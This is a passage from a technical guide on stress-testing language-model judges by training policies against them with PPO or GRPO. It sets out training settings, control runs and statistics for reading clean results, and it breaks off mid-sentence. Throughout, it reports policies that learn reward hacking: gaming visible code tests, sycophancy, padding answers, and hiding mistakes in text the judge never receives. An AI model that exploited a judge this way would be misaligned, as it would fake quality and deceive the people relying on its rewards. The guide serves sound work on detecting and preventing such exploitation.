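In the second stage the Auditor is frozen too, and a new policy trains with PPO on J × A² (A³ for programming), where J is the judge's score and A is the Auditor's output. On 1,000 answers that the reward model scored similarly high, the Auditor's average output was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Squaring these leaves a typical genuine answer with 79% of its reward and a typical exploit with 4%. The formula works only if scores are positive. Multiplying an exploit's score of −2 by 0.04 would raise its reward to −0.08, so a tester whose judge gives negative scores has to shift them above zero first.

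Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, so the two repairs can be compared. These results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests |
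|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO, original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| PPO, original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced both kinds of exploitation more than retraining did, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The researchers say this is because a policy can eventually get around a judge repaired once, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. That can't be the whole reason, since the Auditor is also fixed by then. The comparison may also be unfair to retraining, because Bukharin and colleagues needed two rounds of attack and repair before their attack stopped working. The Auditor also needs access to the reward model's activations, so it can't be used with judges behind an API, and the training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

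Even with the Auditor in place, the policy gamed the tests in 18.4% of cases, nearly five times the rate before training. A frozen reward model multiplied by a frozen Auditor is another frozen judge, so it needs its own stress test.

The retest should use the original starting policy and the same recipe, so the onset is comparable. Starting from a policy that has already learned to exploit a judge would distort the result. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on gaming code tests, its sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%, though the training didn't reward sycophancy. The retest should also include the old failures, because a repair can undo an earlier one. The Auditor was trained partly on a store of 1,000 past exploits that it had found hard to detect, and reducing the store to 250 raised the final rate of gaming from 18.4% to 25.0%.

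The developer also has to check that the repaired judge still grades ordinary answers well. Shihab and Afrin's repaired judge got better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, but its scores became less accurate estimates of the probability that a solution was correct, which matters if training uses the scores directly.

Repairing a single flaw may delay exploitation very little. Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern completely, which is as good as a perfect repair of that flaw. The policy still exploited another pattern only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

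## Training settings that change the conclusion

Two testers can train the same policy against the same judge and reach opposite conclusions about the judge because their training settings differ. Most settings that restrain the policy or weaken its training signal make the judge look harder to exploit than it is. A few other settings, such as careless handling of unfinished answers, produce failures caused by the test rather than the judge.

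### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a judge of the same size, using several strengths of KL penalty. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they used no penalty in their other runs.

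If the penalty works like early stopping, a strong one can end the climb before the gold score turns down. Gao and colleagues found that the judge's score eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose it rises by 0.8 for each unit of d. The penalty subtracts β·d², so the policy maximises 0.8·d − β·d² and settles at

d = 0.8 / (2β).

Dividing β by four therefore multiplies the final KL divergence by 16. The table applies this scaling to two judges whose gold curves have the form R = d(a − b·log d), both with a = 0.6.

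| Penalty β | Final KL divergence | Gold gain, judge with b = 0.2 | Gold gain, judge with b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 25 nats | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.02 | 400 nats | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Under the strong penalty, both policies' gold scores rise until the end of training, and the judges look similar. Under the weak penalty, the first judge's policy has lost all its gains by the end, while the second judge's policy is at its peak.

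The bias reverses if the tester plots the gold score against the judge's score. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the judge's score in these runs without measurably raising the gold score. This widened the gap between the two scores, which makes the judge look worse.

In other experiments, a KL penalty did not reliably prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in GRPO runs against their non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge, and saw similar exploitation at every weight. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained policies in rule systems with known loopholes, and a KL penalty only marginally changed the share of loopholes the policies found.

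*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the opposite. Its judge had 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer to each grade-school problem and gave a score from 1 to 5. When nothing restrained the policy, the judge's score rose sharply but accuracy peaked early, and the policy filled its answers with stray brackets and markup. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this.

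Part of the disagreement may arise because the same β can restrain the policy strongly in PPO and weakly in GRPO, or the reverse. PPO subtracts the penalty from the judge's raw score, so a given β restrains the policy less when the judge's scale is wider. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation within each group, which removes their scale, and applies the penalty separately.

The gradient paper also tested a penalty on the size of the gradient. A policy trained with the penalty against a weaker judge did as well as one trained without it against a stronger judge. This is useful to a developer, but in a stress test the penalty would hide the difference between the two judges.

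The main run should have no KL penalty, or a very small one if training is unstable without it. A second run with the developer's penalty tests whether the policy can exploit the judge when that penalty is in place. For both runs, testers need to record the spread of the judge's scores, the final KL divergence and the penalty coefficient β.

### Prompt difficulty and the scaling of advantages

Lyu and colleagues let the policy try each problem eight times, then put the problems it solved once or twice in a hard set and those it solved five to seven times in an easy set. They compared twelve pairs of GRPO runs, with the two runs in each pair differing only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only in the run on the hard set, and no pair showed exploitation only on the easy set. Patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems, while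 an exposure of about 2 could be enough for a pattern to spread on hard ones.

The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the faulty patterns on both sets. But an accepted answer counts for more there. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer therefore gets the advantage

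(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

With one accepted answer in eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.5. (The 2.6 given earlier comes from dividing by 8 instead of 7 in the variance.) With six accepted, q is 3/4 and the advantage is 0.54. Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones, so the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on the hard set.

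A faulty pattern also has to do better than the policy's other answers. Its average advantage is proportional to

(acceptance rate of the pattern − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this value is 0.98 when q is 0.21 and −0.06 when q is 0.64. Training therefore promotes the pattern on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones, where honest attempts succeed more often.

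The two sets differed in source as well as difficulty, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on easy and hard sets from a single source. Easy prompts also do not protect every judge. Wang's judges accepted 47 to 78% of the starting policies' answers to grade-school problems, and most of these judges still began to fail within a few dozen steps. The errors in Wang's runs were ordinary mistakes that the policies already made often, in fluent solutions, and the reward was a graded score instead of a yes or no.

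A common way of choosing prompts would remove many of the hard ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to sample four to eight answers to each prompt and keep only prompts where the reward model passes 20 to 80% of the answers, repeating the selection every 500 steps. A prompt with one accepted answer in eight falls below the lower limit, even though an accepted exploit has its largest advantage on such prompts. Once a policy fools the judge with more than 80% of its answers to a prompt, the upper limit excludes that prompt too, so the training curves omit the prompts where the policy exploits the judge most.

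Most of the difficulty effect should carry over to PPO. If the value model has learned that the judge accepts 20% of answers to a hard prompt and 64% of answers to an easy one, an accepted answer beats the prediction by 0.80 on the hard prompt and by 0.36 on the easy one, a ratio of 2.2. PPO implementations often divide all advantages by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which leaves that ratio unchanged. For the same acceptance rates, GRPO's formula gives advantages of 1.87 and 0.70, a ratio of 2.7. But the effect disappears in PPO if the value model makes the same prediction for hard and easy prompts, because an accepted answer then gets the same advantage on both.

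PPO lacks the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without this division, the advantage of a single success would be nearly three times smaller in a group of 8 and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the division weights a small improvement at success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That weight is 7.1 at a success rate of 2% and 2.0 at 50%, but without the division it is the same at every rate. A PPO run may therefore need more steps than a GRPO run to learn to exploit a flaw in the judge on prompts where almost nothing else earns a reward.

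The choice of scaling may matter little in ordinary training. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, compared scaling by group, by minibatch and not at all, and found no significant difference in test performance or answer length. But those runs measured how well the policy learned to reason, not how quickly it found a judge's errors.

A tester should include prompts that the starting policy seldom solves, and report exploitation separately for hard and easy prompts. If the prompts are far too hard, however, the policy can almost never earn reward by solving the task, so quality will decline more steeply than it would for a developer whose prompts better match the policy's ability.

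### How the tester reads the score

To get a reward from a language-model judge, the tester can take its most likely verdict, average several sampled verdicts, compute the expected score from the probabilities of the possible grades, or use the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities). These methods can give quite different rewards for the same answers.

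Suppose a judge gives "yes" a 2% probability for an ordinary wrong answer and a 10% probability for a wrong answer with a certain flaw.

| Readout | Plain wrong answer | Wrong answer with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Average of eight sampled verdicts | 0.02, standard error 0.05 | 0.10, standard error 0.11 |
| Expected score | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Logit difference | −3.9 | −2.2 |

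If the reward is the judge's most likely verdict, both answers get the same reward, so training cannot favour the flaw. If the reward uses eight sampled verdicts, the flawed answer gets at least one "yes" 57% of the time and the plain one 15%, which is a noisy but usable signal. The expected score and the logit difference show the flawed answer's advantage every time. A policy can then combine several small flaws until together they change the verdict, which a run rewarded only with the most likely verdict could easily miss.

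Rewards can also saturate at the top of the scale. If the judge assigns a 99% probability to one answer being good and 99.9% to another, the expected scores differ by only 0.009, while the logit differences are 4.6 and 6.9. With expected scores and batch scaling, a PPO policy learns almost nothing from such a pair. Its behaviour may then level off because the reward can barely rise further, even though the judge has more flaws to exploit.

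GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, which does not always help. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation models, shows that if seven of the eight answers in a group have equal rewards and the eighth has a slightly higher one, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 however small the difference. GRPO then reinforces a tiny but real bias in the judge as strongly as a full success. It does the same with random noise, for example when one of eight sampled verdicts happens to differ. Scaling over the batch keeps such advantages in proportion to the difference in reward.

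A tester needs to rescale logit differences before comparing judges. Wang's reward was σ(aG + b), where G is the logit difference, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a and b were fitted to answers sampled before training. The chance of a correct answer rose about ten times as steeply with G for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge as for the 7-billion-parameter one, mostly because the larger judge's raw scores were more spread out. If PPO used G as the reward with a fixed β, the KL penalty would be much weaker relative to the reward for the larger judge, and differences in the results would partly reflect that.

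The tester also has to decide how to score an answer when the program cannot read the judge's verdict. Lyu and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as rejections. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges produced malformed output 5 to 10% of the time before their second round of training and less than 1% afterwards. Rejection is the safer rule, since a middling score would reward a policy for making the judge's verdict unreadable. But rejection can make the judge look stricter than it is, so the results should include the share of unreadable verdicts.

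The main run should use the same readout the developer plans to use. If that readout is a plain verdict, the tester can still log the logit difference at every step. If the difference rises steadily while the verdicts stay the same, the policy is moving towards a flaw that a longer run may reach.

### Length caps and cut-off answers

Every run limits how long an answer can be. Wang used a limit of 256 tokens, Lyu and colleagues used 1,536, and Liu and colleagues used 2,048. A tight limit can hide a judge's bias towards long answers, because the policy can't write them. It can also make the judge seem flawed when it isn't, because the judge has to grade answers that are cut off.

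Cutting a response short can help a wrong answer by removing the error. In Wang's example, the solution's only mistake is the last addition, so stopping one line earlier would leave only correct steps. A judge that checks each step would have no error to find, and a judge that grades the final answer may mark the missing answer correct because the steps before it are correct.

In one of Wang's runs, a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters accepted 99.97% of the complete wrong answers and 97% of the wrong answers cut off at the limit. With the same policy, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99.9% and 88%. By then, both judges accepted nearly everything, and truncation made acceptance slightly less likely. These results show that a small judge may not notice a missing conclusion, but not that the policy gained anything by leaving it out. Without the rates for complete wrong answers,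 the 97% could be mistaken for evidence of a truncation exploit.

A solution can also be truncated before it reaches the judge. Wang gave the judge only the first 1,500 characters of each solution. Lyu and colleagues gave their judges only the last boxed answer, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. A policy can exploit either rule even if the judge has no flaws, for instance by putting its mistake in text the judge doesn't receive.

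The usual protection against unfinished answers is to give them a fixed low score, such as the −1 in the summarising experiment by Huang and colleagues. That score has to be lower than any the judge normally gives. If the reward is a raw logit difference and an ordinary wrong answer gets −4, an unfinished answer at −1 scores higher than a wrong one, and the policy will learn to ramble until it reaches the length limit.

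Testers should report both length limits and the share of answers that reach them during training. If that share grows, they should repeat the run with a higher limit. A length bias will then produce even longer answers, while a flaw caused by cutting answers off should become rarer.

### Adapters or full training

An adapter such as LoRA saves memory, but it also restrains the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved a model's weights about a seventh as far as full training did, and left unchanged the embedding and output layers, which translate between tokens and the network's internal states. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends LoRA partly because it limits how far a policy can drift, but that is a disadvantage in a test that should provoke drift.

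The most direct evidence on PPO comes from *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* (2023), which measured the share of correct facts in biographies of 183 people. The share was higher before PPO than at any later checkpoint. Training the full model lowered it to 34.5%, while the most comparable adapter run ended at 39.4%. A tester using an adapter would have seen that PPO reduced accuracy, but underestimated by how much. Removing the KL penalty from the adapter run made little difference, with a share of 38.4%.

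Training with an adapter can also hide differences between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained policies on three reward signals, two from individual judges and one from an ensemble. After full training, the policies scored 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330 on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts. With adapters, all three scored 0.295. The paper concludes that the adapter's capacity, not the quality of the reward, limited the result. The adapter-trained policies also wrote answers a quarter to half as long as those of the fully trained policies, so a test with adapters could miss a judge's preference for long answers.

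However, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites PPO experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model in which adapters matched or slightly beat full training. It also cites reinforcement learning work in which even adapters of the lowest rank performed about as well as full training. One explanation is that a reward carries little information per answer, so a small number of weights can store what the policy learns. Learning a flaw such as always adding the same phrase should take very little capacity.

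Training an adapter is therefore a reasonable way to find simple flaws, but it gives weaker evidence when a judge passes or two judges do equally well. In those cases, the tester should train at least one policy in full, or use a higher-rank adapter if memory doesn't allow that. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence helps show whether the adapter run was merely slower.

### Policy size and starting checkpoint

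Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave similar results.

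The larger policy also moved less in KL divergence over the same number of steps, so a tester who counts steps could mistake slower movement for a sounder judge. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a better model of the human-written examples it learned from, without optimizing harder against the judge. They tested only two policy sizes and call for a more careful study.

Wang tested two smaller policies, and the larger one was slower to exploit one judge but faster to exploit another. Neither study shows a consistent bias from using a small policy, even though Gao and colleagues' larger policy had 500 times as many parameters as their smaller judge. But neither tested a policy with more than 6 billion parameters.

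The policy's starting checkpoint can matter more than its size. Liu and colleagues trained three policies with the same recipe, and only the one that started from Llama reached the top of the public benchmark by deceiving its judge. They attribute this to the difference in starting models. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, one judge failed against one of three versions of the same policy but not against the other two, whose outputs exploited the judge's weaknesses less often. A judge tested against a single starting policy can therefore look sound by chance. A better minimum is two starting policies from different model families, with their names and versions in the report.

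### Learning rate, clipping and the value model

There is little or no evidence from runs that changed one of these three settings and nothing else. Their likely effects follow from how PPO works.

A low learning rate makes the judge look robust because the policy moves less from its starting point. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough estimate of how far a weight can move. Wang's shortest runs had 150 updates at 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00045. The longest runs of Liu and colleagues had 1,200 steps with four updates each at 10⁻⁶, or 0.0048, about ten times as far. A flaw that appeared late in Liu and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been out of reach in Wang's. The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues has a similar problem because the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning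 rate of the runs without one.

Clipping controls how fast a rare pattern can spread. Lyu and colleagues let a token's probability rise by 28% per update, instead of the usual 20%, before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. If the probability rises by the full amount at every update, a token takes 16 updates to go from 1% to 50% with the 28% limit and 22 with the 20% limit.

Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might show different trends.

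Reusing each batch for too many updates can also weaken the attack. *Magistral* reports worse performance with more than two minibatches per batch. A tester can log the share of tokens whose ratio reaches the clipping limit. If that share is high from the start, the updates are probably too large, or there are too many per batch.

The value model is the part of PPO for which the judge experiments of 2026 offer the least guidance, because GRPO has none. A value model that starts from random predictions weakens the attack. A warm-up avoids some of this by training it alone for the first few batches while the policy stays fixed. Progress is easy to measure with the explained variance,

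1 − Var(actual reward − predicted reward) / Var(actual reward).

The explained variance of PPO's value function is 0 if the function always predicts the same number and 1 if its predictions are perfect. A judge that survives a run in which explained variance stayed near 0 has hardly been attacked.

### Number of steps

A short run can only make a judge look better, because it misses flaws that emerge late, such as the one Liu and colleagues found after 700 steps or more. When a run ends at step 150 without onset, the correct entry is "later than step 150", not "never". Wang's statistical model treats such runs this way, so they still contribute to the estimated onset.

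It is better to fix the number of steps in advance, and extend the run if the judge's score or the KL divergence is still rising at the end, than to stop because accuracy is improving. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of the policy's training answers peaked. The policy was becoming more consistent while also exploiting the judge.

### Settings, bias and remedy

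| Setting | Likely bias | Remedy and what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong KL penalty | Judge looks sounder, because the run settles early | Main run with little or no penalty; report β, score scale and final KL |
| Only easy prompts, or a filter on pass rates | Judge looks sounder | Include prompts the policy seldom solves; report results by difficulty |
| Scaling of advantages | Batch scaling may delay rare flaws; group scaling magnifies noise | Report the method and group size |
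| Most likely verdict as reward | Hides flaws that raise the score without changing the verdict | Match the developer's readout; log the graded score too |
| Unreadable verdicts | Rejection can flatter the judge; a middling score creates a loophole | Count them as rejections and report their share |
| Tight length cap | Hides length bias, and can create false flaws | Score unfinished answers below all others; repeat with a higher cap |
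| Adapter | Can understate damage and hide differences between judges | Repeat a passed test with full training; report the rank |
| Small policy | No consistent bias up to 6 billion parameters; unknown for larger policies | One run at the intended size |
| One starting checkpoint | Judge may pass or fail by chance | Two or more, from different families |
| Low learning rate | Judge looks sounder | Compare at equal KL; report the rate and number of updates |
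| Tight clipping | Probably delays onset; untested | Report the limits and the share of clipped tokens |
| Poor value model | Probably makes the judge look sounder; untested | Warm up the value model; report explained variance |
| Few steps | Misses late flaws | Extend runs that are still changing; report "later than step N" |

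## What a run that finds nothing shows

Some stress tests end with the judge accepting no more wrong answers than it did at the start. Either the judge is sound or the attack was too weak to expose its flaws, and the curves look the same in both cases. Most of the settings just discussed can weaken an attack, so a tester may get a clean result by accident. Control runs help tell the two explanations apart.

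### A clean result that did not last

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a run in which the policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. A program compared each answer with the reference answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge reconsidered the answers that the program had rejected. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when the program was the only grader. But when the researchers fine-tuned the same judge to grade more accurately, the policy exploited it.

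The original judge also had flaws, and it often accepted worthless answers that the researchers wrote for it. Lyu and colleagues later compared it with another judge on hard problems. It was the less accurate of the two, and one run in three exploited it. That was the only run in which the most exposed pattern earned about two rewards per step from the start. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Lyu and colleagues used smaller policies with planted patterns. Still, the first policy probably wrote the damaging kinds of answer too rarely for training to reinforce them.

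### A judge with a flaw built in

A positive control is a run against a judge with a known flaw. If the policy does not exploit that judge, a clean result against the real one is weak evidence that the real one is sound. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer without a boxed result. The policy began exploiting it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, an average of two per step. With this recipe, the policy could therefore find a flaw that earned reward about that often, but a run of 100 steps would have been too short.

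This control gives no assurance about flaws that produce undeserved rewards much less often. To estimate how rare a flaw the run can detect, a tester can add a rule to the real judge that accepts any answer containing a certain harmless phrase, then repeat the run with rarer phrases. Using the real judge keeps the prompt and score scale the same as in the main run. At 256 answers per step, a phrase that appears in 1% of answers produces at most 2.6 undeserved rewards per step, and one that appears in 0.1% produces at most 0.26. If the policy learns to use the first phrase but not the second, a run that finds nothing is evidence only against flaws that answers trigger about as often as the first phrase.

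A judge with a natural flaw can also serve as a control. Lyu and colleagues used the fine-tuned judge that had failed in the earlier study, and it failed again on hard problems. On easy problems, all three runs against that judge found no flaw, and neither did the three runs against each of the other three judges. Since the flawed judge passed too, those 12 results are no evidence that any of the four judges is sound.

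### What the starting policy wrote

A policy cannot exploit a flaw if it never writes the answers that expose it. Lyu and colleagues also trained a policy without planted patterns against the fine-tuned judge. Only five of its 76,800 answers showed any of the 14 patterns, and it exploited nothing. Even if the judge had rewarded all five, that would have been far too few, since every pattern that spread had earned at least 234 rewards before it did. The policy also exploited nothing in three more runs without planted patterns against the most vulnerable judge in the study, but it exploited that judge in all three matching runs with planted patterns.

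A clean result from an ordinary policy can be useful to a developer who plans to train the same policy for the same number of steps, but it is weak evidence about the judge. A tester can use the training logs to help determine which kind of clean result they have.

| What the logs show about a faulty pattern | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| The policy almost never wrote it | Nothing about how the judge treats it |
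| The policy wrote it often, and the judge rejected it | The judge resists this pattern |
| The policy wrote it often, and the judge often accepted it, but it did not spread | The judge has the flaw, but these settings kept training from exploiting it |

xVerify, a judge with half a billion parameters, is an example of real resistance. It accepted none of the planted patterns on more than 0.4% of problems. No policy exploited it in six runs, although the same three starting policies all exploited other judges. At that acceptance rate, even a pattern found in 4% of answers would earn only about 12 rewards in 300 steps. Huang and colleagues also saw no exploitation when they trained against a judge of this type, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

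Measuring exposure beforehand shows whether the tester can learn anything new from a run. In 13 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, at least one pattern had an exposure of 1.92 or more, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of those 13. A clean result at that exposure would have been surprising, and therefore informative. For one 27-billion-parameter judge, no pattern would have earned more than 0.17 rewards per step. A clean result was almost certain, so Lyu and colleagues decided not to train against that judge.

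### Training on true labels

The gold-reward control repeats the recipe with the gold standard as the reward. Wang did this with the answer key, in two runs of 150 steps for each policy, and tested the trained policies on 500 new problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The judges' rewards were therefore why it had failed to improve under them. Wang had predicted no detectable gain from the control.

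The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. One run lost 0.8 points and the other gained 5.2. When this policy's accuracy stays flat under a judge, the tester cannot attribute that to the judge, because true labels did not detectably help either. The policy may still be able to learn, since the interval includes a gain as large as the bigger policy's.

A steep fall in accuracy is still evidence against the judge, because the training recipe alone did not cause one. The smaller policy ended at 32% accuracy when trained with true labels, about where it started, but fell to 2% when trained against the weakest judge.

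The gold-reward control can't replace the positive control, because a policy too weak to improve at a task can still learn to exploit a judge. The smaller policy made no measurable progress in mathematics, yet it fooled two of the judges almost completely.

### More consistent answers that look like learning

Accuracy on training answers can rise even when the policy has learned little. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. If training raises the 40% to 90%, sampled accuracy more than doubles, but the policy's most common answer was already right before training. This effect is called sampling sharpening.

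Wang compared sampled answers with greedy ones, which use the most probable token at each step. A gain counted as sharpening if sampled accuracy clearly rose and the upper end of the interval for the change in greedy accuracy was below that rise. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's sampled accuracy had risen by 12.9 points and its greedy accuracy by 0.4. Most of the gain came from problems that the policy's greedy answers already got right, where its sampled accuracy rose from 33% to 67%. The larger policy showed the same pattern, but its sampled accuracy also rose from 12% to 22% on problems that its greedy answers got wrong, so a little of its gain may have been real learning.

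Sharpening also occurred with true labels. The share of the smaller policy's training answers that were correct rose from 23% to a peak of 47%, whether the reward came from the answer key or the 7-billion-parameter judge. Greedy accuracy did not detectably improve in either case. The early rise therefore comes from the training recipe and is not evidence for or against the judge.

A tester who sees only the training curves could easily mistake sharpening for a sign that the judge is sound. The larger policy began to exploit the 3-billion-parameter judge after about 23 steps, but the policy's training accuracy still rose from 51% to 74% by step 90, so the judge's score and true quality seemed to be rising together.

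Counting a problem as solved if any of four sampled answers is right doesn't remove the effect. If each sample is right 33% of the time, at least one of four is right 80% of the time. If each is right 67% of the time, at least one is right 99% of the time. Wang had not expected this measure to rise, but it rose by 10 points for one policy and 20 for the other.

When Wang remeasured the starting policies' greedy accuracy, it was 31% and 58% instead of the logged 33% and 61%. The differences exceeded the one-point tolerance set in advance, and Wang did not find the cause. They probably don't affect the conclusion, because each gain compares two measurements made in the same way. Testers can avoid most of the confusion by recording both sampled and greedy accuracy on the same new problems, before training and at every checkpoint.

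### Searching for a stronger attack

A positive control shows that an attack works on one flawed judge, but the same attack may be badly tuned for another. The judge experiments offer little evidence on this, though research on simulated robots provides an analogy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, attacked policies that control walking and running robots. The policy stays fixed, like the judge in a stress test, while an attacker learns to make the robot fail by slightly distorting its sensor readings.

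The researchers trained six control policies, each with a different defence, and attacked each one with 432 attackers trained with PPO. The attackers differed in two learning rates (six values each), the activation function (two), the strength of a bonus for random behaviour (three) and PPO's clipping range (two). For each defence, the researchers picked the strongest 5% of these combinations of settings, or about 22. These sets overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned against one defence could easily make another look robust.

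The type of attack also mattered. One defended robot normally scored about 5,780. The strongest of 600 attackers of one type reduced its score only to about 4,700 (81%), while the strongest attacker of another type reduced it to about 1,620 (28%). Averages over attackers were also misleading, because the robot with the best average still failed catastrophically against some attackers.

Andam and colleagues also tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 attacker settings. None contained a stronger attack than the full grid's best, although the larger samples came close. Small searches may fail because they often miss the strong settings. If 5% of settings give a strong attack, a random sample of 7 has a 30% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 56 has a 94% chance.

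The analogy is limited because the robots' networks had only two layers of 64 units, and the attackers altered a policy's inputs instead of writing answers for a judge. Few testers have the compute for hundreds of language-model runs per judge, but they can try several learning rates and starting policies. When comparing judges, they should repeat this search for each one, because settings tuned on judge A and reused on judge B will tend to make judge B look more robust. The report should include the run in which each judge did worst and the number of settings tried.

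### A decline without exploitation

True quality can also fall without any exploitation of the judge. The example is again an analogy, this time from learned simulators, which predict how well a robot's control policy will perform. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested such simulators on two tasks with 45 policies each. The simulators ranked the policies well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. They then trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps against the frozen simulator, much as a tester trains a policy against a frozen judge.

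Performance in the real environment fell by an average of 22 points on one task and 29 on the other. The simulator's predictions also fell, by about 5 and 17 points, when they should have risen if the policies had been exploiting it. One policy lost more than half of its real score while its predicted score barely changed, from 371.6 to 372.9. Ariq and Ahmad call this a model-blind collapse. The extra training damaged the policies, and the simulator's predictions reflected only part of the damage.

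A PPO run against a judge could fail in the same way, for example because the learning rate is too high or the value model is poor. If the gold score falls but the judge's score doesn't rise, the run has not shown that maximizing the judge's reward makes a policy worse. The tester should count the run as neither an exploit nor a clean result, record that the judge did not detect the damage, then fix the training and run the test again.

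### What a few clean runs can rule out

Suppose the controls work and n independent runs all come out clean. If each run has a probability p of exploiting the judge, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Highest exploitation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
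| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four runs that find nothing are therefore compatible with a judge that training exploits about half the time. Wang saw such variation when training the smaller policy against the 7-billion-parameter judge, where one run in four reached a fooled fraction of 0.5. If that is the true rate, there is a 32% chance that four new runs would all stay below 0.5.

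Based on the average run time in each stage of Wang's study, 59 runs would take roughly 55 to 115 hours on an A100 GPU. Liu and colleagues' longest runs took 7,680 GPU-hours each, so 59 of them would take about 453,000 GPU-hours, which is more than almost anyone could run.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and runs from the same starting policy usually aren't. Lyu and colleagues' 33 main runs with planted patterns, for example, used only three starting policies. Suppose ten clean runs come from two starting policies. If runs from the same policy always had the same outcome, the ten would count as two, and the upper limit would be 78% instead of 26%. The right limit is somewhere between those figures, so a new starting policy usually gives a tester more information than another random seed.

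Fewer runs are needed if each run is good at finding flaws. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the judge has an exploitable flaw. If each run has a 25% chance of finding such a flaw, four clean runs lower the tester's estimate to 24%. If each run has a 75% chance, they lower it to 0.4%. Graded positive controls can give a rough idea of this detection rate, at least for flaws similar to the planted ones.

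Whether a run counts as clean also depends on the threshold. When Lyu and colleagues lowered their threshold from five percentage points to 2.5 and required one evaluation above it instead of two, the number of exploited patterns in their 24 core runs rose from 9 to 12. Even a checkpoint with no exploits in 200 answers could have a true exploit rate of up to 1.5%.

### How to word a negative result

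"The judge is robust" claims more than any such test can support. A negative result should name the judge, the attacker, the starting policy, the training budget and the gold standard, and state what the controls showed. With invented details, it could read:

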